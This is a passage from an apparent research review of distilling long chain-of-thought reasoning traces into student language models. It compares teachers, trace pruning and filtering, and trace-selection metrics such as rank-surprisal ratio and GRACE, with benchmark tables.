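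The improvement is less certain than those averages suggest. About three quarters of it comes from AMC23 and AIME, which together have 100 problems. Deleting only some of the verification steps gave mixed results, with averages of 57.3% to 59.0% for Qwen and 53.6% to 57.1% for Llama. Both students had learned long reasoning from R1 before the experiment. The Qwen student still wrote about 3,900 tokens per answer after training on traces without checks, only 9.5% fewer than after training on full ones. The experiment therefore shows that a student that has already learned long reasoning can do without more examples of checking, but it doesn't show that a new student could learn to reason without them.

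The further training may have hurt both versions of the student. On MATH500, the Qwen student scored 82.8% after training on full traces and 86.0% after training on pruned ones, but DeepSeek had originally reported 92.8% for it. The test settings differ, but pruning may have helped mainly by reducing this harm.

When the researchers deleted connecting phrases from the verification passages but kept the steps, both students' averages fell to about 30%. This drop may not mean that the phrases are essential, because the students may have been giving their answers in a form that the checker couldn't read. Both students scored 2.5% on AMC23 but 28.3% on the harder AIME, a pattern that poor reasoning is unlikely to produce.

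*Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed only text near the end of correct traces. Qwen3.5-27B found the point in each trace where the reasoning already supported the answer, and deleted the unnecessary text after it. The table shows the average score on MATH500, AMC23 and GSM8K.

| Student | Teacher | Full traces | Trimmed traces |
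|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | DeepSeek | 41.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-235B | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek | 81.3 | 83.3 |

The gain was large for the small Llama student and slight for Qwen, whose improvement came mostly from two or three extra problems on AMC23. Shorter traces alone didn't produce the Llama student's gain. When He and colleagues cut the DeepSeek traces at random places, removing about as much text as an automatic version of their method, the student averaged 29.0%, compared with 49.3% for the automatic version. Random cuts can remove steps needed to reach the answer, so they test the effect of losing those steps as well as the effect of length.

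The deleted text also seems to have made the answer less clear. The probability that a separate model assigned to the right answer rose over the earlier part of each trace, then fell over the deleted part.

In *STOP*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cut traces at the first correct statement of the answer. They used the same two DeepSeek students as Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, but trained each on its own correct responses to a set of 1,000 problems. The table averages the two students' scores.

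| Training traces | AIME 2024 | GSM8K and MATH500 | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 87.5 | 71.6 |
| Full | 56.7 | 85.8 | 76.1 |
| Cut at the first correct answer | 43.3 | 87.2 | 72.6 |

Training on cut traces shortened answers by 32.5%, compared with 9.9% for full traces. Full traces gave a higher overall score, but only because of AIME, the hardest test. Cut traces did slightly better on the two easier tests. Xu and colleagues also examined the Qwen student's responses to medium-difficulty MATH500 problems. After training on cut traces, the share of steps spent on verification fell from 30.9% to 24.0%, and the share spent on backtracking fell from 7.9% to 4.3%. The cuts had removed only text after the answer, yet the share of steps that tried new ideas rose from 23.1% to 32.6%.

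### A reading that fits most of the evidence

Doubt may be most useful while a model is still looking for an answer, and checks after that may be more dispensable. Before it has an answer, a student may follow a wrong approach without meeting an obvious contradiction, and a "wait" gives it a chance to change course. The experiments that suppressed doubt did so throughout the trace, and the students got much worse. He et al. and Xu et al. left the search for the answer intact, and their students did as well or better on most tests.

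This reading also helps explain why first answers matter. Kang and colleagues count everything before the first candidate answer, including any backtracking, as part of the first try. A student that corrects itself by abandoning two bad approaches before stating a right answer therefore gets credit for a good first answer.

The value of doubt also seems to depend on how varied the problems are. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* compares chemistry with mathematics, using on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student that is shown the solution. On 2,400 chemistry questions of only six types, this training made the model more accurate and more concise. On about 14,000 varied mathematics problems, it reduced the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's Qwen student by about 40%. A student that has practiced a type of problem many times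 can use a familiar method without much checking.

A teacher that sees the solution doesn't always harm the student, even in mathematics. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2026) used the same general setup with Qwen3-8B and raised its average on four competition tests from 47.6% to 49.5%. Also training the student to match the teacher's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, raised the average to 55.4% and changed the student's use of uncertainty markers less than the original setup did.

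Kang and colleagues' main result is the hardest to reconcile with this reading. Their students improved when the traces included more confirmation after the answer, while He and colleagues' students improved when such text was removed. Student size may explain part of the difference, since the large gains from trimming were all in a 3-billion-parameter model, which may lose track of a long response. Where the traces were cut may also matter. Kang and colleagues cut at the first statement of an answer, while He and colleagues cut only once the reasoning supported the answer, which could leave one useful check in place.

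A direct test would use two copies of the same set of traces, removing expressions of doubt only before the first answer in one copy and only after it in the other. Both copies should lose the same number of tokens. Some of the students should have no earlier training on long traces, because a student that can already check its work may not need more examples.

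## Why do equally correct traces from two teachers produce different students?

Two teachers can solve the same problems correctly and still produce students of very different ability. In one comparison of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a student scored 21 points higher after training on gpt-oss traces than after training on R1 traces, even though it could predict R1's traces much more easily. The teachers search for answers differently. R1 often proposes ideas without following them up, which explains part of the gap.

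### The same problems, two teachers

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected about 500,000 hard mathematics problems, each with one trace from R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, and another from gpt-oss-120B. They kept only traces that reached the right answer in under 32,000 tokens. They trained separate copies of four base models on each teacher's traces, using the same settings and almost the same number of training steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The average covers MATH500, AIME 2024 and 2025, and two other sets of contest problems.

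| Student | AIME 2025, R1 traces | AIME 2025, gpt-oss traces | Average, R1 traces | Average, gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.5 | 77.7 | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 41.3 | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.0 | 58.9 | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The Qwen students scored about five points higher when trained on gpt-oss traces than on R1's. Nearly all of that gain came from the harder tests, since their MATH500 scores differed by at most 0.6 points. Training loss was nevertheless lower on R1's traces, where it settled at 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.6 on gpt-oss traces.

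R1's students write longer answers, so the 32,000-token limit on test answers could have lowered their scores. Raising the limit to 96,000 increased the R1-trained Qwen2.5-7B's score from 49.5% to 54.9%, but the copy trained on gpt-oss traces improved too and stayed ahead. Training for up to 4,500 steps instead of 1,500 didn't close the gap either.

An earlier comparison, *Learning to Reason* (Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues, 2025), found almost no difference in accuracy. It trained two 12-billion-parameter models on traces from either gpt-oss or R1, using 242,000 problems that both teachers had solved. On AIME 2025, Nvidia's Nemotron model solved 83.3% of problems after training on either teacher's traces, while an older Mistral model solved 30.0% with gpt-oss traces and 23.3% with R1's, a difference of two problems. But these scores count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is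 right, so they can hide the kind of gap in average success that Li, Xi and colleagues found. The students trained on R1's traces also wrote two to six times as many tokens as those trained on gpt-oss traces.

Neither experiment could equalize everything. In Shmidman and colleagues' experiment, R1's traces averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's about 3,500. Each student trained on about 11.5 billion tokens, so the R1 student saw its training set three times and the gpt-oss student saw its set nearly 14 times. Li, Xi and colleagues also matched training steps, so their gpt-oss students may have seen each problem more often too, but their longer training runs make the extra repetition a less likely explanation for the gap.

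### Where the loss comes from

Li, Xi and colleagues measured the student's loss on each token. After training, about 75% of the tokens in R1's traces had a surprisal below 0.1, so the student gave them a probability above 90%. Most of these were routine, such as the digits of a simple sum. Much of the loss came from a small share of tokens, often words that mark a turn or a new step in the argument. In R1's traces, these included "Perhaps", "Another" and "probably", which tend to introduce a different idea. In the gpt-oss traces, they included "Thus", "indeed" and "yields", which carry the current idea forward.

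These words were about equally hard to learn from either teacher. Their average surprisal fell from 3.54 to 1.53 for R1 and from 4.08 to 1.78 for gpt-oss. The overall losses differ mainly because R1's traces contain more routine text. To illustrate with invented shares, suppose that 10% of R1's tokens have a surprisal of 1.53, 30% of gpt-oss's tokens have a surprisal of 1.78, and all the other tokens have a surprisal of 0.1. The average losses are then 0.24 for R1 and 0.60 for gpt-oss, which is close to the real losses, even though the student learned R1's difficult words only slightly better.

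R1's traces could also be easy for a student to predict because it has already trained on similar ones. Shmidman and colleagues give this explanation for their Nemotron model, whose earlier training included R1 traces. The model's loss on R1's traces started low and hardly changed. The explanation doesn't apply to Llama-3.1 or Qwen2.5, which came out in 2024, before R1.

### Branching and deduction

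Li, Xi and colleagues compared how the teachers reason by taking 100 traces from each, covering the same problems, and splitting them into steps of about a sentence. DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled each step as proposing a new idea, deducing something from the previous step, verifying a result, or backtracking. Its labels matched those of human experts on 92.5% of a sample of 200 steps.

| | R1 | gpt-oss |
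|---|---|---|
| Average steps per trace | 260 | 113 |
| Steps that propose an idea | 33.3% | 22.5% |
| Steps that deduce | 62.0% | 74.6% |
| Chance that another proposal follows a proposal | 53% | 34% |

R1 does more deduction in total than gpt-oss because its traces are more than twice as long, but it makes only about 1.9 deductions for each idea it proposes, compared with 3.3 for gpt-oss. It also tends to propose ideas in bursts. If the chance of another proposal stays the same throughout a burst, about 15% of R1's bursts contain four or more proposals (0.53³), compared with 4% for gpt-oss (0.34³).

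Students pick up this habit. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another after training on R1's traces than after training on gpt-oss traces. In one problem, a parabola intersects a copy of itself rotated 60 degrees about the origin. The R1-trained student suggested four ideas in a row without calculating anything, including solving the problem numerically and looking for a point that the rotation leaves in place. It also tried to guess the solution from the required form of the answer.

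### Deleting steps and filtering traces

If many of R1's steps are dead ends, removing some at random should do little harm. Li, Xi and colleagues deleted 10% of the steps from every trace and retrained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-32B. Scores fell clearly with the gpt-oss traces, but with R1's they barely changed and on a few tests rose. The pattern was the same for Qwen3-8B-Base when they deleted 20% or 30%. This shows that R1's traces contain more text that a student can do without, but not that the extra text is harmful.

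Filtering the traces is a better test of harm. The researchers ranked R1's traces by the share of reasoning steps that contained words such as "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively", then trained students on different parts of the ranking for the same number of training steps. The table gives the students' average scores on the five tests.

| Student and token limit | All traces | Least branching 90% | Least branching 80% | Least branching 50% | Most branching 50% | Longest 20% removed |
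|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 32,000 | 57.4 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 56.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000 | 49.5 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 55.8 | 50.5 | 48.4 |

Every filter that removed the traces with the most branching raised scores. The nine gains range from 0.8 to 3.6 points, with a mean of 1.9. The paper's summary highlights the largest, an average gain of 3.6 points. Removing the longest traces instead lowered scores by 2.9 to 6.5 points, probably because hard problems need long traces. So the benefit of removing branching traces doesn't come from shorter training data.

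The fairest comparison is between the two halves of the ranking, which are the same size and share no traces. Students trained on the half with less branching scored 2.4 to 5.3 points higher. But the halves contain different problems, and R1 may branch most on problems that make poor training data for some other reason. Ranking several R1 traces of the same problem would rule this out.

Branching also explains only part of R1's disadvantage. With the 32,000-token limit, the best filter closed 42% of the gap between R1 and gpt-oss for Qwen3-8B-Base and 35% for Qwen2.5-7B. The paper reports no filtering results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had by far the largest gap.

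### Repeating an idea and trying a wrong one

R1 can also be the better teacher. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the original R1 with QwQ-32B-Preview on 6,000 problems that both had solved. Qwen2.5-32B scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 after training on R1's traces and 46.7% after training on QwQ's. The other three students also scored higher on AIME with R1's traces, although Llama-3.1-8B did worse with them than with QwQ's on a set of olympiad problems.

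The researchers then edited the traces. They had a language model divide each one into separate approaches and checks, then grouped those that used the same idea. In one version, they removed all the repeats but kept at least one example of each idea. In another, they also removed approaches that led to wrong results. The model lightly rewrote the remaining text so it read smoothly.

| Student and teacher | AIME, original | AIME, no repeats | AIME, no repeats or errors | MATH500, original | MATH500, no repeats | MATH500, no repeats or errors |
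|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, QwQ | 33.3 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 85.3 | 87.7 | 84.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, QwQ | 16.7 | 23.3 | 15.0 | 65.3 | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, R1 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 40.0 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R1 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 61.7 | 62.8 | 65.5 |

Removing repeats from the traces mostly helped, but also removing wrong approaches mostly undid the gain. Luo and colleagues suggest that removing the wrong approaches reduced the variety of ideas and deleted mistakes that the teacher later corrected. The AIME results are noisy, since a gain of 6.7 points is only two problems. Qwen2.5-14B's AIME score fell to 38.3% when the researchers removed just one or two repeats from R1's traces, but rose to 53.3% when they removed them all. It is unclear why removing some repeats would hurt when removing all of them helped.

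Still, the experiment suggests that branching is wasteful when the teacher tries a fourth version of the same idea, or mentions an idea and drops it in the next sentence. A student can learn more from an approach that the teacher works through and then rejects.

### Stronger models that teach worse

A teacher's own test scores are also a poor guide to how well its traces will train a student. *OpenThoughts* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples from each of three teachers. When the examples were mathematics problems, the student averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests after learning from QwQ-32B, 64.8% after R1 and 49.0% after Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Yet R1 outscores QwQ-32B by 8 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 23 on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. *OpenThoughts* used the finished QwQ, while Luo and colleagues used an earlier preview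 version, so the two studies don't contradict each other. QwQ and the student are both Qwen models, which may have helped.

The same project tested whether filtering answers could make up for a weaker set of traces. It had R1 write 63,200 answers to mathematics problems, then selected half of them in different ways. Training on a random half gave an overall average of 41.6%. Keeping answers that a GPT model judged correct gave 40.0%, and removing answers with long paragraphs, as DeepSeek had done when it built its own training set, gave 38.0%. Training on all 63,200 gave 41.9%. Changing the teacher from R1 to QwQ gave 44.2%, a higher average than any of the filters produced.

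In a successor paper, *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer over many turns. They trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 records of such work from each of five teachers. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, and the two Terminal-Bench sets test work at a command line.

| Teacher | SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench style, easier set | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
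|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 |
| GLM 5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| GLM 4.6 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five at these tasks but the worst teacher on all three tests. One possible reason is that OpenAI doesn't reveal its models' full reasoning, whereas GLM and Kimi are open models whose traces anyone can record. The student may therefore have seen GPT-5.3-Codex's actions but little of the reasoning behind them.

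Raoof and colleagues also found that dropping records with fewer than five turns produced better students, even with the same total amount of training text. Like the damage from removing R1's longest traces, this suggests that traces are often long because the task required it.

The ranking of teachers can also change with the student. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), Huang, Yang and colleagues trained the finished Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length, on gpt-oss traces for programming problems. The model's score on one programming test fell from 18.8% to 8.7%.

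### What training loss can predict

Researchers have sometimes read a low loss as a sign of good training data. Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) do so in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, which compares three teachers on 1.89 million shared prompts. They had each teacher answer a prompt repeatedly until an automatic check accepted the response, then trained Qwen2.5-32B on each teacher's accepted responses. They used a separate 32-billion-parameter model to measure perplexity, which rises and falls with average surprisal.

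| Teacher | Perplexity of traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 2.5 | 84.3 | 72.2 | 98.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.0 | 79.4 | 62.2 | 93.9 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.9 | 70.9 | 52.8 | 95.8 | 57.0 |

The traces from Beike's AM-Thinking-v1 had the lowest perplexity and training loss, and they produced the best student. But R1's traces produced a worse student than Qwen3's on three of the four tests, despite having slightly lower perplexity. AM-Thinking-v1 also had an advantage because Beike developed it from Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model as the student. Its traces would be familiar to that student whatever their quality.

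Lower perplexity was also associated with better students in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), which trained small models on summaries of court opinions. Summaries by Qwen3-14B had lower perplexity than those by GPT-5-mini or human experts, and the models trained on them performed best. The paper notes that it didn't control for summary quality. *Compress-Distill* reports a counterexample. Qwen3.5-9B reached a lower loss on bare answers (0.289) than on raw traces (0.314), but was far less accurate after training on the answers.

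The mixed results make sense, because the loss measures two things at once. Averaged over many traces from one teacher, it is approximately:

loss = teacher's own uncertainty + mismatch between student and teacher

The first term is the entropy of the teacher's writing, which training the student cannot reduce. If a teacher chose between two equally likely words at every position, a student that imitated it perfectly would still have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If a teacher always wrote the same sentence, the student's loss would soon reach zero, even though it had learned only that sentence. The loss of 0.6 on gpt-oss traces could therefore mean that the students imitated gpt-oss badly, or that its next word is often hard to predict even for gpt-oss itself. With open models, researchers could distinguish these explanations by subtracting each teacher's surprisal on its own traces from the student's.

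Within one set of traces, the teacher's uncertainty is fixed, so a falling loss on held-out traces means the student is getting better at imitating that teacher. The loss doesn't measure whether the teacher is worth imitating. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) even treats high surprisal as a possible advantage, as long as the unexpected tokens are still plausible under the student's predictions, because a student can learn little from a trace it already predicts well.

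## Does a trace have to suit the student?

Small students often learn more from traces that resemble their own writing than from a strong teacher's unedited reasoning. But a student learns nothing from a trace it would have written anyway. The more successful methods therefore use traces that demonstrate something the student can't yet do, in wording to which the student already assigns high probability.

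### When the student leaves the teacher's path

Lu also notes that SFT gives the student no practice in the situations it will meet when it writes alone. In the puzzle of making 19 from 3, 5 and 8, a weak student might write 3 × 8 = 27, which a strong teacher would hardly ever do. The student then has to continue from a line unlike those in its training data, which makes a second mistake more likely, a problem researchers call compounding error.

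Suppose a student reproduces each step of a solution with probability 0.99, and a single slip ruins the rest. Its chance of completing 200 steps without a slip is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

This calculation overstates the problem, because a student can repair some of its slips. Suppose a student slips with probability 0.01 at each step and, once off track, recovers with probability 0.1 at each later step. Its chance of being on track then settles at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the trace is. Without repair, even halving the slip rate would raise its chance of completing 200 steps to only 37%. The calculation also counts every departure from the teacher's text as a slip, including harmless ones such as writing "so" instead of "thus".

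SFT can work well despite the mismatch. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) combined the skills of several teachers in one student, and found that carefully tuned SFT on teacher-written traces did about as well as on-policy distillation. It also cites earlier work in which SFT matched a specialist teacher when teacher and student shared a base model. Such a student already writes much like its teacher, so it may rarely reach a state that the teacher's traces don't cover. A student far smaller than its teacher has less in common with it.

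### Small students and long traces

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems. The first comparison was between long traces, written by QwQ-32B-Preview, and short ones, written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The second was between traces from two chat models of very different sizes, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on five mathematics tests.

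| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
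| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and every larger one did better with long traces. The teacher's size mattered less for small students. Only the three smallest learned more from the 3B teacher, by 0.8 to 3.5 points.

Small students trained on long traces often get stuck in loops. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long R1 traces and attributed more than 60% of its wrong answers to repetition.

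Li, Yue and colleagues got better results by mixing one long trace with every four short ones. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9% with the mixture, compared with 43.4% with short traces alone and 40.3% with long traces alone. More than half of the 2.5-point gain over short traces comes from three more correct answers on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Llama-3.2-3B also did best with the mixture, by 2.0 points.

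The gap doesn't seem to be a fixed limit on small models. It was narrower for a 1.5-billion-parameter student that specialized in mathematics. DeepSeek's student of the same size, also built on a mathematics model, solved 83.9% of MATH500. Its training set included about 600,000 reasoning samples, roughly 80 times as many as in this experiment.

### Why the closest trace teaches nothing

If closeness were all that mattered, the ideal teacher would be the student itself. The mathematics of SFT shows why that fails. Let p(x) be the probability that the student writes trace x. Training on x moves the student's weights along the gradient of log p(x), the direction that makes x more probable. Averaged over the traces the student writes, this gradient is

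Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

When a student trains on its own traces, each trace changes the weights, but the changes cancel out on average. Self-generated traces therefore help only if someone selects among them, for example by rejection sampling. Even then, they cover only problems the student can already solve some of the time.

*In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small base model reached only 4% accuracy in mathematics when used as its own teacher. But its answers were close to random, so they contained neither good content nor anything new.

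### Measuring familiarity and novelty together

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* offers a measure that penalizes both extremes. It combines a token's surprisal with its rank, which is 1 for the token that the student considers most probable, 2 for the next, and so on. The rank-surprisal ratio (RSR) of a trace is

RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

A lower score is better. A trace scores well if its tokens are improbable but still among the student's top-ranked predictions. If the student assigns every token a high probability, the surprisal in the denominator is tiny and the ratio is high.

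Suppose a student usually starts the number puzzle by multiplying the first two numbers. The table scores two invented openings, counting each word or symbol as one token. The second opening works backward from the target, using the fact that 19 + 5 is 24, which is 3 × 8.

| Opening | Token probabilities | Ranks | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try 3 × 5 first | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.12 | 4.5 |
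| Add 5 to 19 first | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 9 | 5.27 | 1.7 |

The second opening scores better because "Add" and "5" are unexpected but rank third. If those two tokens had a probability of 0.0005 and ranked below 100th, the score would be 12.8, far worse than either opening's score.

The researchers tested RSR with 11 teachers and five students. Each teacher answered 5,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers trained every student on every teacher's traces. For each student, they compared the ranking of teachers by RSR with the ranking by the student's final score. The correlation averaged 0.86, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.49 when they ranked teachers by average surprisal instead, 0.23 when they used the teachers' accuracy, and 0.01 when they used the teachers' size.

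The exact correlation depends on capping ranks at 100. It falls to 0.70 with a cap of 50 and is 0.82 with a cap of 500. Each student's ranking also includes only 11 teachers. In a second, more convincing experiment, the researchers chose one of 33 candidate traces (three from each teacher) for each problem and trained the student on the chosen set.

| Student | Random choice | Lowest surprisal | Lowest RSR | Best single teacher |
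|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 34.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 77.4 |

Choosing the most familiar trace was little better than choosing at random for most students, while choosing by RSR added 6.4 to 8.4 points. Choosing by RSR barely beat using the best single teacher, but a developer can compute RSR before training. Finding the best teacher by trial took 33 training runs per student, three for each teacher.

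Panigrahi and colleagues measure fit with gradients instead. They divide a sample of a teacher's responses into C parts and calculate

GRACE = (1/C) × Σᵢ Tr(A₋ᵢ⁻¹ Bᵢ)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. h is the student's gradient for one response, reduced to fewer dimensions and scaled by the logarithm of the response's length. Bᵢ is the average of hhᵀ over part i. A₋ᵢ is the same average over all the other parts, but with every gradient rescaled to length 1 and a small constant added to the diagonal of the resulting matrix. A low score means that training on the responses would make modest changes to the student, in directions that the rest of the sample also covers.

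Across 15 teachers, GRACE's correlation with the results of students of 1 to 3 billion parameters reached 0.86. Choosing a teacher by GRACE instead of by the best test score improved a student's results by up to 7.4%. GRACE was less reliable in the RSR experiments, which used long traces and mostly larger students. Its correlation there averaged 0.59.

### Repairing the student's own attempts

RSR can only choose among existing traces, whereas REDIST, the method in *Beyond the Answer*, makes new ones from the student's attempts. The researchers used questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages, such as finding a film's director in one and the director's nationality in another.

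In REDIST, the student makes four attempts at each question. If its best attempt has the right answer, a second model revises the reasoning to remove unsupported claims and spell out missing steps. If no attempt succeeds, the second model is also given the right answer and repairs the reasoning to reach it. A frozen copy of the student then reads each candidate trace and tries to answer the question. REDIST keeps the trace that makes the right answer most probable, as long as the copy also answers correctly.

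The second model provides the new content, and the student's draft keeps that content in a familiar form. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. All the training questions came from MuSiQue, so 2Wiki tests whether what the student learned carries over to another dataset.

| Training data | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Answers without traces | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 |
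| Student's own traces, chosen by the frozen copy | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| New traces, written without seeing the draft | 55.4 | 48.3 |
| Revised and repaired traces (REDIST) | 58.4 | 68.6 |

REDIST beat training on bare answers by only 2.2 points on MuSiQue but by 20.7 points on 2Wiki. Hiding the student's draft from the second model removed all the improvement on 2Wiki, even though that model had the same passages and access to answers. This is good evidence that starting from the student's own reasoning matters, at least for transfer.

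The repairs helped, since leaving the failed attempts unrepaired lowered the 2Wiki score from 68.6% to 62.6%. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that mathematics traces written toward a known answer made students much worse. The supplied passages may explain the difference, because the second model can find real support for the answer in them instead of inventing a path to it. The frozen copy's check is weaker protection against invented reasoning, since a trace that only asserts the right answer could pass it.

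### Choosing among a teacher's corrections

Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, also start from the student's mistakes. They sample five solutions to each mathematics problem and sort the failures into three types:

- Stubborn: at least 60% of the answers are wrong, and at least 80% of the wrong ones are the same.
- Inconsistent: at least 60% are wrong, but the wrong answers vary.
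- Sporadic: some answers are wrong, but fewer than 60%.

The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, then writes five corrections suited to the type. It attacks a stubborn mistake from several angles, supplies a complete method for an inconsistent student, and changes as little as possible for a sporadic one. The researchers discard corrections with wrong answers and score the rest by

score = (1/N) × Σ log p(token | problem, correct beginning, earlier tokens)

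Here p is the student's probability, and the sum covers the N tokens in the first eight sentences after the student's first error. The student trains on the correction with the highest score. This rule favors the text most familiar to the student, but it can't select what the student would have written anyway, because every candidate corrects an error the student made.

The researchers tested the rule on the same problems, with one trace for each. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.0% across five tests with corrections chosen by the rule, 76.6% with correct ones chosen at random, and 75.9% with solutions the teacher wrote without seeing the student's mistake. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the scores were 80.0%, 79.0% and 78.1%.

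Scoring the whole correction instead of its first eight sentences gave Llama 77.3%, only 0.7 points better than a random choice. Zhu and colleagues argue that the later tokens dilute the score because they are easy to predict once the reasoning is back on track. The instructions to the teacher mattered more than the scoring. When the teacher used one minimal-correction prompt for every type of failure, Llama fell to 72.9%, below its score with the teacher's ordinary solutions.

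### Changing the voice or the individual tokens

*TraceForge* keeps a strong teacher's answers but replaces its reasoning traces. The original data was 5,000 steps, including reasoning, from coding tasks carried out by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A Qwen model wrote a new trace for each step in the style of Qwen models. The student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, scored 68.3% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, when trained with the new traces and 64.6% when trained with the originals. On MBPP+, a stricter version of MBPP, it scored 59.5% with the new traces and 52.4% with the originals.

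The HumanEval+ gain is six problems in a single, unstable training run. The student trained on the original traces led by ten points at one intermediate checkpoint and trailed by 34 at another. On MBPP+, the student trained on the new traces led at all five checkpoints. But the new traces may differ from the originals in content and length as well as style, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style. Rewording human solutions also raised scores, though the cause is similarly uncertain.

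*In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) adjusts the teacher's traces one token at a time. The teacher proposes each token, and the method accepts it if the student gives it a probability of at least 1%. Otherwise the student supplies the token, and the teacher continues from there. The student was Qwen3-0.6B, and the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the average score over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

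| Training traces | Average score | Tokens below 1% probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.95 | – |
| R1 | 20.64 | 6.70 |
| 7B teacher alone | 20.34 | 2.98 |
| Student's own correct traces | 25.80 | 0.00 |
| Interleaved, 0.3% threshold | 24.45 | 2.02 |
| Interleaved, 1% threshold | 27.21 | 0.09 |
| Interleaved, 10% threshold | 26.41 | 0.06 |

The student's own traces contained no very improbable tokens, and training on them didn't measurably improve it. The interleaved traces worked slightly better because the teacher still chose nearly every token. At the 1% threshold, the student replaced only 0.64% of the tokens. The teacher working alone wrote improbable tokens almost five times as often as that, which suggests that one replacement can prevent the teacher from writing more improbable tokens later.

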